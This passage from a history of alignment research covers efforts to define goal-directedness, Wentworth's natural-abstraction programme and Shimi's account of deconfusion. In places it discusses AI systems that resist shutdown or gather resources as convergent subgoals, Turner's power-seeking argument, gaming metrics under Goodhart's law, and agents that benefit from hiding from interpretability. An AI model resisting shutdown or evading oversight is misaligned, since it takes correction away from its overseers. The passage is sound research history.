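For example, a robot that finds its charger from eight of ten starting points has a generalization score of 0.8 before the correction. If it takes 12 steps where the best route takes 6, its efficiency is 0.5. Another number measures how well a simple mechanical model predicts the robot, so researchers can compare the two kinds of explanation. Far-sightedness, one of the review's five tests, has no number of its own. Some settings were also missing, including how much better than random the trained agent must be.

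Shimi presented these numbers as "behavioral sufficient statistics" for goal-directedness. He said they were not a definition, although an earlier version of the post had called them one. He hoped researchers could use them to discuss questions such as whether a system has one true goal. He provisionally answered that it does if one goal's generalization score is far above the others, perhaps twice the next highest.

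### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, first objected to the name "sufficient statistic". In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some question. If a researcher knows that her measurements follow a bell curve but doesn't know its centre or width, the mean and variance of the sample are all she needs to estimate both. To use the term, Shimi would have to argue that nothing else about a system's behaviour could bear on its goal-directedness, and he had not tried to. Shimi admitted this, but he thought it was still productive to make the claim and see whether researchers could use the numbers to answer concrete questions.

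Wentworth's more serious objection was that the formulas were ad hoc. Shimi measured explainability by subtracting the value of the action the system chose from the value of the best action, then dividing the result by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system takes one worth 8, the error is (10 − 8)/10, or 0.2. Adding 90 to the value of every action changes neither the goal nor any preference between actions, but the error falls to (100 − 98)/100, or 0.02, which makes the system look ten times better explained.

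This fault is easy to repair. If Shimi had divided by the gap between the best and worst actions, adding a constant would have made no difference. But Wentworth had offered the fault only as an example. He also wanted to know why Shimi had used averages and maximums rather than some other operation, and the repair leaves that question open. He argued that if several formulas seem equally plausible, people do not yet understand the concept well enough to measure it. Each formula is then only a proxy, he said, and will fail under Goodhart's law once someone optimizes for it. For instance, an AI developer who wanted a good explainability score could get one by adding a large constant.

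After a private conversation, Shimi agreed with him. Shimi compared the arguments for a definition to a set of equations. If the equations have many solutions, presenting one of them as *the* solution is misleading. He said he had spent the past few days looking for arguments strong enough to leave only one. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness* page, an index of posts on the topic, lists no new formula by Shimi after that.

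Another commenter asked whether a lower number meant a safer system. Shimi replied that he had avoided a single score because the pattern across many goals could be informative. For example, a system with one goal that generalizes much better than any other might be especially prone to the problems Shah had described. The hypothesis was reasonable, but Shimi had devised the numbers before working out what they were for.

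### The retraction

On 8 August 2021, in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness*, Shimi admitted that he had contradicted himself. He had argued that deconfusion should always start from applications, meaning the purposes for which someone wants a clearer concept, but also that work on goal-directedness should not. "I was wrong," he wrote of the second claim, and he thanked Wentworth, whose own rule is to begin with three use cases, for challenging him on it. Ignoring applications had slowed him down because he had followed digressions without any way to check their relevance and had missed lines of research that became obvious after even a quick look at the applications.

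Shimi then listed the four applications he found most important, and the constraint that each puts on a definition:

- **Convergent subgoals.** Any system that could resist shutdown or gather resources for the sake of its goal should count as highly goal-directed, though not every highly goal-directed system needs to behave like this.
- **Replacing optimal policies.** Researchers often imagine an AI system that pursues its goal perfectly, but for complicated tasks nobody can build one. Even AlphaGo does not play Go perfectly. A definition should cover systems that are competent without being perfect, but it should not cover everything.
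- **Inner alignment.** The arguments about mesa-optimizers should apply to all goal-directed systems, including those that do not run an explicit search. The definition should also cause less confusion than the term "mesa-optimizer" had.
- **Approval-directed systems.** Paul Christiano had proposed AI systems that take whichever action their overseer would approve of most. These should come out as less goal-directed than systems that simply maximize something. Shimi shared this intuition but could not yet argue for it convincingly.

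These constraints were a much clearer test of a definition than agreement with a collection of intuitions, some of which Shimi did not share. A definition that rated an approval-directed assistant above a pure maximizer, for instance, would be wrong for his purposes. Two of the constraints also required the concept to be broad enough to include every system with convergent subgoals, but narrow enough that the arguments about mesa-optimizers applied to everything it included. If someone found a trained system that had convergent subgoals but to which those arguments did not apply, no definition could meet both constraints, and Shimi would have learned that he was dealing with two concepts.

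The retraction also partly vindicated Kokotajlo, who had asked in January for a definition that serves the risk arguments. At the time, Shimi had found that Omohundro's arguments only restated the idea he wanted to define. In August he made more progress on the same subject by asking different questions. He planned to list systems with and without each convergent subgoal, see what each group had in common, and look for simple conditions that each subgoal requires.

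A day later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he corrected his earlier claim that researchers could define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. He still thought the concept mattered because of the range of behaviour it picks out, but he accepted that researchers would probably have to look inside a system to detect it. He said he could be wrong if this range of behaviour proved impossible or impractical to formalize, in which case researchers should turn to other approaches. He had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible, and he did not say how much failure would persuade him.

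The last post by Shimi on the subject that LessWrong lists is a review of Orseau's paper, dated 13 August 2021. A reader of the August post on applications later asked for a retrospective on the project. Shimi offered to write one and asked what would be most useful. The reader wanted to know what Shimi had done right and wrong in his method, and what his earlier self had most needed to hear. The exchange ends there, and a June 2026 copy of the index contains no retrospective.

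### Who used the work

Other people found the literature review useful almost at once. In March 2021, Mark Xu, who was doing research at MIRI under Evan Hubinger, used the review's five properties in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* to summarize what it means for a system to behave as if it had a goal. He then asked how a system might represent and use a goal internally. A system can behave as if it had a goal without representing one internally, just as one type of machine can imitate the behaviour of another while working quite differently inside.

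Morgan Rogers continued the project more directly. *Goal-directedness*, from January 2022, introduced his work on deconfusing the concept. The Long-Term Future Fund supported this work, and Shimi supervised it. Rogers started from the literature review but did not accept all of it: in a comment, he advised against associating competence with goal-directedness, which seems to conflict with the review's claim that more goal-directed systems are more efficient. Between January and August he published five posts, collected as *Goal-directedness via explanations*, in which he tried to formalize the concept as a foundation for examining arguments about AI risk. The last post received no comments. By then, the project had produced an accessible survey and several partial formalizations, but no definition that other researchers had adopted.

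### A score based on prediction

In 2024, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, from universities and Google DeepMind, published a more successful formalization in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They also began with Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with predictions based on pure chance.

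Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. There is cheese to the left or the right, with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves either towards it or away from it. To measure how goal-directed the mouse is with respect to the cheese, a researcher first constructs a set of model mice. For each possible rate of success, the set contains the most random mouse that succeeds at that rate. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how good it is at getting cheese. The researcher then finds the model that best predicts the real mouse, and calculates

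MEG = (average log probability under the best model) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions. The second term is the score of someone who predicts by assigning every action the same probability. With two actions and natural logarithms, log(1/2) is about −0.69. Three cases show how the measure works:

- A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable. The best model gives each of its moves a probability of 1, and log 1 is 0. Its MEG is 0 − log(1/2), which equals log 2, or about 0.69. This is the highest possible score with two actions.
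- For a mouse that moves at random, the best model also assigns a probability of one half to each action. It predicts no better than chance, so the mouse's MEG is 0.
- For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Its MEG is −0.50 + 0.69, which is 0.19.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to measure how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They noted that anyone who dislikes this result could give a negative score to a mouse that does worse than chance.

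MEG does not have the fault that Wentworth found in Shimi's formula. MacDermott and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same nonzero number, leaves the score unchanged. They also proved that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. The measure still would not fully satisfy Wentworth, because the proofs show that MEG has these desirable properties but not that it is the only measure that does, and because they chose how to treat the cheese-avoiding mouse partly for simplicity.

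The measure does better on some of the 2021 tests than on others. Explainability is built into it, and it allows for incompetent systems because the models cover every level of success. It does not rate a system as more goal-directed for being far-sighted. In fact, when a system can affect a distant outcome only through certain earlier events, it is provably at least as goal-directed towards those events as towards the outcome. Someone who suspects that an AI system has a goal for next week can therefore look for evidence tomorrow. If the goal is unknown, she can take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, but she must first choose which variables those functions may depend on. The algorithms were tested only in small experiments.

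*Measuring Goal-Directedness* does not mention Shimi's project in its discussion of related work. It traces the idea to Dennett and names Orseau's paper as the closest earlier work, and Shimi had relied on both. The two groups had some contact. In 2020, Shimi credited Tom Everitt, one of the later paper's four authors, with suggesting that arguments about mesa-optimizers might apply to goal-directed systems in general. This shows that the two groups were thinking about the same problem, but it is not evidence that MEG came out of the forum project.

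### Can anyone measure it objectively?

Some people doubted that goal-directedness was a precise concept. In a later LessWrong thread, one commenter compared the effort to deconfusing the concept of a chair, a useful category that may have no exact definition. Another replied that existing AI agents obviously pursue goals, namely the instructions people give them, but agreed that the comparison was roughly right.

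In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argued more systematically that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because researchers can measure only how well a system fits the formal model they have chosen for it.

Several of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are variations on the mouse. If the grid has no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese and one that wanders at random may behave identically. MEG is then 0 for both, but they observed that every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed, since 0 is also the highest score available. They also replaced the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse's choice affects the outcome then depends on how the researcher describes the situation.

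These cases are less damaging than they look. A score of zero is sensible when a system's behaviour gives no evidence about its goal, and a researcher can get better evidence by putting the mouse in a different grid. Shimi's generalization number was an average over many environments, so it did not depend on a single uninformative one.

A harder problem is how to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or keep for later, or it may want something yellow. If all of these goals lead to the same movements, MEG cannot distinguish between them. Testing the mouse with yellow plastic would rule out one possibility, but others would always remain. Shimi had included the complexity of a goal partly to help choose between goals with similar scores, though preferring simple goals is a modelling choice.

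Knowing the application also helps, because a researcher needs to distinguish only between goals that would lead to different behaviour in the situations she cares about. If she wants to find out whether a system will resist shutdown, it may not matter whether the system wants cheese or yellow things, because either goal could give it the same reason to resist. The choice of model is still not objective, but two researchers who agree on a model, a utility function and the data will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accepted that such measures could be useful tools in suitable settings.

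They also pointed out that MEG treats a single agent in isolation. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation for AI agents that deal with people and each other. They suggested observing how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents.

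Rajcic and Søgaard also criticised the search for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment only weakly supports such a general claim, because a network that sorts points into two groups hardly has a goal in the sense that the mouse does. They were criticising a paper by Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, who had also studied the activity inside running networks, which may be much easier to interpret than raw weights.

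Rajcic and Søgaard cite no forum posts, although some of the people they cite were active on the forums. Xu had written on LessWrong in April 2024 about measuring goal-directedness. Shah, whose posts had prompted Shimi's project, co-wrote a 2025 paper on language models with Everitt. Rajcic and Søgaard wrote that Everitt's team first measured what a model could do and then asked how far it used those capabilities on a task. The 2021 review had similarly distinguished having a goal from being good at achieving it.

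Research on the concept continued in 2026. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests in which researchers intervene on a system to find out whether it stores and maintains information about a goal or only appears to have one. LessWrong lists a March 2026 study that evaluates the goal-directedness of language model agents through both their behaviour and internal representations. In February 2026, the user zulupineapple posted an essay there titled *Chess bots do not have goals*.

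## Wentworth's independent theory of agency

John Wentworth, whose objections had led Shimi to abandon his formulas for goal-directedness, wanted a theory of agency that would cover bacteria, cats, markets and trained neural networks as well as people. His programme became the most sustained independent attempt to start alignment research by clearing up confusions about agency. He published the plan in December 2021 and updated it in each of the next three years. In September 2025 he and his collaborator David Lorell wrote up its main mathematical result.

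### Why clarification comes first

*The Plan* (2021) proposes first sorting out "our fundamental confusions about agency" and then building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them, which Wentworth called ambitious value learning. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working before artificial general intelligence (AGI) killed everyone. His median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

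Wentworth did not call this work deconfusion in 2021, though he used the word in a later version. By "fundamentally confused" he meant that researchers lack the right frames for thinking about agency and alignment. They don't know which questions matter most, which approximations work, what they can safely ignore or how to divide the problem into parts. Engineers who put satellites into orbit know these things and can expect their knowledge to apply to the next mission. Alignment researchers can make up answers, but Wentworth thought most would not carry over to new kinds of systems. An approximation that suits one class of neural networks may fail for a bacterium or the next network design.

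Engineers usually improve a product by building a version, measuring it and trying again. This works only if the measurements improve as the product gets closer to the goal. Increasing the range of gliders won't get anyone to the moon, and Wentworth thought that people who iterated on the available measures of alignment were making the same mistake.

Wentworth planned to change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He estimated that it would take that long, including a safety margin, to put together a makeshift solution from whatever people understood by then. Until that point, he expected even partial gains in understanding to be worth far more than anything else he could do. The policy is reasonable if researchers can tell when AGI is that close, but he did not explain how they would know.

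Wentworth did leave room for engineering. He wanted to build a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would reliably measure the high-level concepts in a system and present them in a standard form. He wrote that if a theory doesn't work in practice, "then we're still confused", which is a clearer criterion of failure than Soares, Leong or Worley had given. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions in the first half of 2022 and expected a workable paradigm in about five years.

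In *We are confused about agency*, one forum writer called claims like Wentworth's overstatements and was about 65% confident that they were simply incorrect. The writer argued that people can be uncertain or ignorant about agency without lacking the concepts they need to begin discussing it, and considered the word "confused" partly an in-group signal. If researchers have roughly the right concepts and only lack answers, they can start experimenting now, and there is much less reason to put clarification first.

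### Was MIRI already doing this?

MIRI had worked on the theory of agency for years and made slow progress, so Wentworth had to explain why he expected to do better. He said MIRI's researchers had mostly asked how to design an AGI with desirable properties, such as stable values, and only secondarily how agents work in general.

Wentworth's example was the problem of tiling agents, agents that make copies of themselves. Someone studying agency in general could use this as a starting point for modelling evolution, adding small copying errors as mutations and comparing the result with real organisms. MIRI instead set up the problem with proof systems that prove things about their successors. This setup suits an AI that has to keep certain guarantees while modifying itself, but Wentworth thought nobody would choose it for studying evolution.

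Scott Garrabrant of MIRI disagreed in the comments. He divided MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras, led by Yudkowsky until 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016 and himself from 2017. The people changed almost completely between eras, but he thought they had all aimed at roughly the same thing as Wentworth, because agency in general is a natural subject for different people to arrive at. The published papers were more about AI than the ideas behind them were. He believed *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI at all before it was edited.

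Wentworth agreed that a vision of the general theory had been behind all three eras, but he denied that working it out had been the main objective for most of MIRI's history. Yudkowsky's early essays, for instance, were mostly about how people can think better. Garrabrant suggested that MIRI might have been more interested in agents that reason about themselves, a class that includes humans but perhaps not bacteria.

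Garrabrant also thought Wentworth should count MIRI's lack of progress at least as heavily as if MIRI had worked on exactly Wentworth's problem for half as long. MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible researchers in this area over the previous decade, so half their time comes to roughly 20 researcher-years. Garrabrant did not consider that a strong reason for pessimism, and he endorsed Wentworth's research. Wentworth later revealed that he had privately expected to need only about three years for the core concepts and five more to put them into practice, betting that a better choice of question would save a great deal of work.

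### True names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), Wentworth hoped that resolving a confusion would yield a "true name", his term for a mathematical definition that keeps capturing what people meant even when someone optimizes hard for it. Most measures fail this test because of Goodhart's law. In a story he retold, planners rewarded a Soviet factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

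Wentworth's main example was a piece of secure equipment that leaks a radio signal. The designer doesn't want the leak to reveal anything about the signals inside, so she makes sure that the correlation between the two is zero. But correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so zero correlation is a reasonable sign of secrecy only until someone looks for other patterns. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1, each with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. The internal signal and its product with the radio signal both average (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so the correlation is zero. Yet an adversary who picks up the radio signal can tell whether the internal signal is 0.

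The designer needed zero mutual information. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other. In this example, the adversary starts with three equally likely values, or about 1.58 bits of uncertainty. A radio signal of 0 leaves no uncertainty. A signal of 1, which occurs two-thirds of the time, leaves two equally likely values, or 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the leak reveals about 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, the adversary could learn nothing from the leak by any method. Wentworth concluded that people can sometimes find measures that are not subject to Goodhart's law, and he wanted equally good definitions of optimization, goals, world models and abstraction.

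In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objected that nobody can confirm that the mutual information between two physical signals is exactly zero, and that in practice it never will be. Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. If a measure is never wrong by more than 1 point, the option with the highest score is at most 2 points worse than the best option, because it may be overrated by 1 and the best one underrated by 1. By contrast, the number of nails was a fair measure of a normal factory's output but a terrible one once the factory made only tiny nails. Very small mutual information is therefore good enough for many purposes. An adversary might still collect a little information from each of many transmissions, but the designer can calculate a limit on the total, which she could not do from zero correlation alone.

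Another commenter observed that robustness to optimization was not the true name of a true name. Wentworth basically agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition. His proposed standard for clear concepts was therefore still partly informal.

Wentworth also acknowledged that people can solve such problems without a true name. Competition and reputation gave manufacturers a reason to make good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets. But people got markets and encryption badly wrong many times. He did not want to rely on luck with powerful AI, because its failures may look fine at first and developers may not get a second attempt. Someone who expects developers to have many chances to notice and correct mistakes has less need for true names.

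Other researchers adopted the phrase. A July 2022 LessWrong post was titled *What Is The True Name of Modularity?*, and people were still linking to Wentworth's essay in June 2026.

### Three use cases

To find a general definition of a concept, Wentworth recommended listing many use cases (situations where someone needs the concept) and working out what they all have in common. His rule was to begin with three. If a concept has a true name, the same definition should emerge from many different instances of it. A definition designed for one or two problems may solve them without being general.

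*The Plan* describes several uses for abstraction. One is to find out whether an AI has a concept that matches the human concept of a tree. Another is to decide which part of a physical system to treat as an agent. A third is to describe what people value, since people care about things like trees and cars, not quantum fields. These problems look different, so a definition of abstraction that solves all three is unlikely to do so by accident.

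Shimi's group had instead started from a list of desired properties, and many different formulas fitted it. A use case is more demanding because the definition has to help someone do something. The definition can also fail in ways the researcher would not have thought to list.

Wentworth made the same complaint about corrigibility in his December 2022 update. He thought the usual lists of requirements for an AI that lets people correct it looked like "a grab-bag of tricks". He advised theorists who have an argument that a concept is natural to start the mathematics from that argument. Yudkowsky had suggested one for corrigibility, which was to imagine an AI that builds another AI and knows it is prone to errors. The first AI would want the second to behave well despite those errors, so a theorist could start by asking what the first would want from the second.

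Use cases suggest a definition. Wentworth thought researchers should also test it by showing, through both proof and experiment, that systems that satisfy it have the other properties people expect of the concept.

### From agency to abstraction

Wentworth's plan included both abstraction and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks) from the beginning. By 2021, he had spent a couple of years on abstraction, which he called the main foundational piece because so many questions about agents depended on it. Interpretability was its most immediate use. If he had learned that AGI was two years away, he would have spent a few more months on his algorithms and then concentrated on applying them to neural networks. After abstraction, he planned to work on selection theorems, which would explain why evolution and training tend to produce certain structures, such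 as separate modules. Episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), an interview about his plan for understanding agency, covered financial markets and the bacterium *E. coli* as well as natural abstractions.

The 2022 update changed the second step. Wentworth no longer aimed directly at teaching an AI human values. He thought that either corrigibility or an AI that does what people mean might be a better target in the medium term. He thought researchers should find out which of these targets an AI could naturally express in its own internal concepts, and he considered this largely an empirical question.

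Interpretability also became central to his forecast for the field. He thought theorists, including Paul Christiano and Garrabrant, had converged on the problem of abstraction, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years alignment researchers would mainly work on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

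His own theoretical work had gone considerably faster than he expected that year and practical application somewhat slower, which he recognised as a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. He had missed his target for efficient algorithms. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but this "basically did not work". A more limited calculation in an image-generating network worked quite well, but he had not written up either experiment. Conferences and training new researchers had taken much of his time.

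By December 2023, Wentworth's main focus was abstraction, and agency was one of several reasons to study it. He divided the work into finding which structures in an environment are natural abstractions and finding which structures inside a trained network are its natural units. He hoped that a "grand theorem" would connect the two, so that interpretability researchers would know what to look for. Without such a theorem, he warned, they should not simply assume that neurons, or directions in a network's activity, correspond to concepts.

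He also described a failed test from a few years before. He had taken equations for how *E. coli* moves in response to chemicals and searched them for a simple probabilistic model of the world. The results were extremely unstable because the equations did not determine a single model. Wentworth concluded that his definition had left out constraints that people rely on when they recognise an agent. He thought a theory of abstraction might supply some of them, which gave him a reason to work on abstraction first.

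### What a natural latent is

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that many kinds of minds that learn in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts. One of Wentworth's earlier results, *The Telephone Theorem*, suggests why. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. A player can lose information about the original message but can't restore what earlier players have lost. The amount left never rises and can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After many steps, the only information that survives is what each player passes on almost perfectly, such as the rough length of the message. If distant parts of the world are connected in a similar way, they share only a few robust facts, which are good candidates for concepts that different minds would have in common.

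Wentworth and Lorell made the idea more precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed. It is natural with respect to two observations if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that neither observation gives any further information about the other once the latent is known. The second, redundancy, is that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about those of a distant one.

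In one exact example, someone secretly chooses red or black, then draws one card of that colour from each of two packs. The colour is a natural latent because either card reveals it and it is the only thing linking the two cards. The suit of the first card meets the mediation condition but not redundancy, because if the second card is the nine of diamonds, the first could be a heart or a diamond.

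The main theorem concerns two people, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about the cards. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but Alice doesn't know Bob's. She wants a guarantee that her latent can be computed from his. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice uses the colour as her latent, Bob can work it out from his own, because his latent has to account for everything the two cards have in common and so must contain the colour. If she uses the suit of the first card, he may not be able to, because he is allowed to use the second card itself as his latent, and he can't work out the first card's suit from that. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each can translate the other's into their own.

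The conditions rarely hold exactly in practice, so the theorem also has a version that allows for errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most were heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because someone who knows it learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. The majority result of the first batch almost satisfies redundancy, because the second batch will usually have the same majority.

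The two batches are likely to disagree only if the coin is nearly fair. A batch of 1,000 flips shows the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful region runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, or 6% of the range. In that region, the second batch leaves roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the majority in the first, which makes an average of about 0.06 bits over all coins. The exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, the uncertainty that remains about the majority for someone who knows the bias is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy:

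0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

A completely unpredictable yes-or-no question has 1 bit of uncertainty, so the bias almost determines the majority result. This deliberately simple example shows that small violations of the conditions do only limited damage.

### What the theorem leaves open

Natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem requires two agents who make the same predictions and agree on how to divide up what they observe. The theorem also concerns only what information a latent contains, so Bob can satisfy mediation by remembering every detail of one observation. An AI that stored every pixel of part of a photograph might have enough information to work out the colour of the bicycle in it without having a separate concept of colour. The theorem guarantees a translation exists but gives interpretability researchers no method for finding the concept in a network. One commenter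 on *The Plan* had already suggested that searching a system for agents or abstractions might be computationally intractable, especially if an agent benefits from staying hidden.

The theorem also does not prove that different minds will use natural latents, which the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Wentworth and Lorell gave only an intuitive argument for this. Every latent that satisfies mediation contains at least the information in the natural one, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use the natural one. They also cited evidence from AI, including networks with concepts that people can recognise and research by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different networks converge on common representations. This evidence supports the general hypothesis but doesn't test the two conditions. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiments on AI systems.

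By March 2023, the programme had attracted enough interest for a separate review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*. Other critics questioned whether natural abstractions would help with alignment even if they exist. A commenter on the 2022 update accepted that an AI would learn about trees, but thought safety might depend on borderline cases, such as whether a palm counts as a tree. Wentworth replied that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that the natural abstraction is a summary of the cluster, such as its average and spread, not its boundary. The commenter objected that an AI has to act on borderline cases and might decide them differently after slightly different training.

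Another commenter on the 2023 version argued that the meaning of many words depends on the speaker's attitudes. For example, nobody says that a delicious pinch of salt has contaminated the chips, because "contaminated" implies that something bad has happened. Wentworth thought a theory could handle this by referring to the speaker's goals without describing them. That may be enough to understand the word, but, as the commenter replied, an AI meant to maximize "human flourishing" would need to know those goals in detail. This is a serious problem for the original second step of the plan, but it matters less for Wentworth's hope of measuring what concepts an AI has.

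In December 2021, Wentworth expected to have a workable paradigm in about five years. Nearly four years later, he and Lorell described the natural latent conditions as a first step. In June 2026, people on LessWrong were still debating whether agent foundations needs empirical grounding.

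## Shimi and Demski on how deconfusion is done

Wentworth's idea of true names describes what conceptual research should produce, and his rule of three use cases is one technique for producing it. Adam Shimi and Abram Demski wrote more directly about deconfusion as work that people could learn to do. Shimi set out its ingredients in June 2021, while he was still working on his goal-directedness project. In September 2022 Demski, who was then at MIRI, proposed a way to find out which concepts need deconfusion.

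### Shimi's definition

Adam Shimi's *Looking Deeper at Deconfusion* (2021) begins with his doctoral thesis on distributed computing, the theory of many machines working on one task. His colleagues expected new algorithms or proofs that some task is impossible. Shimi instead took a formalism that others had introduced as an abstraction of the familiar models. He supplied the missing mathematical connection between it and those models, and explained what the abstraction left out. He published several papers, but neither he nor anyone else knew what to do with them. He later decided that he had been doing deconfusion.

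He had read Soares's 2018 post several times without noticing this. He had taken the word to mean either fundamental research like MIRI's or distillation, which means explaining existing results more clearly. He thought others made the same mistake, and that researchers working with present-day machine learning wrongly concluded that deconfusion had nothing to offer them.

Shimi defines deconfusion as dissolving confusion about something by reducing it to ideas that people understand better, with an application in mind. The requirement of an application was controversial. Theorists are tired of inventing practical uses for their work, and Shimi admitted that his own thesis funding application had mentioned internet-connected appliances. Some early readers objected that certain kinds of deconfusion have no application. Shimi answered that anything can count as one, including curiosity, and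 that he was only making explicit that people always have some reason for clarifying an idea.

This answer makes the condition too easy to meet to rule out a badly chosen project. It still gives the researcher a direction, because she can look for the version of a concept that helps with her purpose rather than for the concept's essence. For example, someone who wants to know whether an AI system will resist being switched off can ignore most of what philosophers have written about goals, while someone who is merely curious about goals has no such guidance. Shimi was still exempting his own work on goal-directedness from the condition, a contradiction he admitted two months later.

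### What confusion looks like

Shimi thought confusion is hard to notice, since a person who can state exactly what confuses her has already begun to clear it up. He did not equate it with the lack of a mathematical model, because people use many ideas quite happily without one. He offered six signs, which the word "goal" can illustrate:

- People contradict themselves. Someone says one day that a thermostat has a goal and denies it the next.
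- They have so many different intuitions that they can't see how to combine them. Goals seem to involve planning, persistence, wanting and success, with no obvious common core.
- They switch between meanings without noticing. Shimi compared this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged, except that here the speaker fools himself.
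- Their intuitions cover only a few of the cases. They may be confident about chess programs and have no idea what to say about a stock market.
- They disagree and never find the point on which the disagreement turns.
- The available words seem to divide the world in the wrong places, so that adding one more word would not help.

Shimi excluded the confusion of someone who has not yet learned what others already know, such as a student who needs time to study a good textbook. This departs from Soares, whose first example was his own confusion about infinity at the age of ten. Shimi's definition covers the confusion of mathematicians in 1700 but not that of the young Soares, who could have learned from others. The distinction is useful because it separates producing a clear idea from teaching it.

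### Handles, languages and translations

The definition does not include a method for reducing a confusing idea to clearer ones. Shimi tried to fill this gap by describing three kinds of product, which he called conceptual tools.

The end product of deconfusion is a handle, which explains the confusing idea in terms of clearer parts. It is called a handle because it gives people something fixed to hold, criticise and modify. The best handle is a formal definition that leaves exactly the right amount of freedom. Shimi also accepted formal definitions with some parts still open, computer models, definitions in ordinary words, lists of examples and even stories. He counted Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* as a handle because a story about how AI goes wrong specifies at least some elements of a scenario.

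Another of his examples was Alex Turner's mathematical account of power-seeking. Suppose that an AI system will end up in one of four final states, and that it can reach only one of them if someone switches it off now and the other three if it stays on. If nothing is known about its goal, each state is equally likely to be the one it likes best, so in three cases out of four it has a reason to stay on. Turner defines power, roughly, as the ability to achieve many different goals. This turns the vague suspicion that most goals lead to power-seeking into a claim that people can prove under stated assumptions or refute.

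A researcher who tries to build a handle may find that she lacks the basic concepts for it. She can clarify those concepts too if this happens once or twice, but if it keeps happening, she needs what Shimi called a language, a set of concepts from which people can build many handles. His examples included MIRI's Cartesian frames and, less obviously, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which divided the alignment problem in a new way and partly defined the pieces. Shimi distinguished the two by asking whether people can use the result directly for the application, which makes it a handle, or must first use it to clarify something else, which makes it a language.

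A translation connects the confusing subject to a field that people already understand, so researchers don't have to invent a new language for it. One of Shimi's examples, which all came from computer science, was Claude Shannon's master's thesis, which connected electrical circuits to logic. Two switches in a row let current through only if A *and* B are closed, while two switches side by side let it through if A *or* B is closed. An engineer can therefore simplify a circuit with algebra. For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" describes a circuit with four switches, but it is equivalent to "A and (B or C)", which needs only three.

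Shimi knew of no examples of translation in AI alignment, so this one of his three products was a hope based on the history of other fields. He did not explain how a researcher could recognise that her problem was an old one in a different form.

At Demski's suggestion, Shimi compared the process to writing a function that the programmer does not yet know how to write. Building a handle corresponds to writing the function, a definition by examples to a list of required inputs and outputs, and building a language to redesigning the surrounding code. Finding a translation corresponds to discovering that an existing library already does the job. The comparison also clarifies some signs of confusion. For example, a programmer with too many unconnected intuitions can list the right output for each case she has thought of, but her program will not work on cases she has not thought of.

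Philosophers already had a similar practice called conceptual engineering, in which they design concepts for a purpose instead of looking for their essence. Shimi thought this was close to building handles but left out languages and translations, and that few people would describe storytelling as engineering. He also preferred "deconfusion" because there was already a long debate about conceptual engineering, whereas the only thing people cited for deconfusion was Soares's original post. This last reason is weaker than it sounds, because some of that debate was criticism that a person trying to turn a loose word into a method could have used.

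### How to check the result

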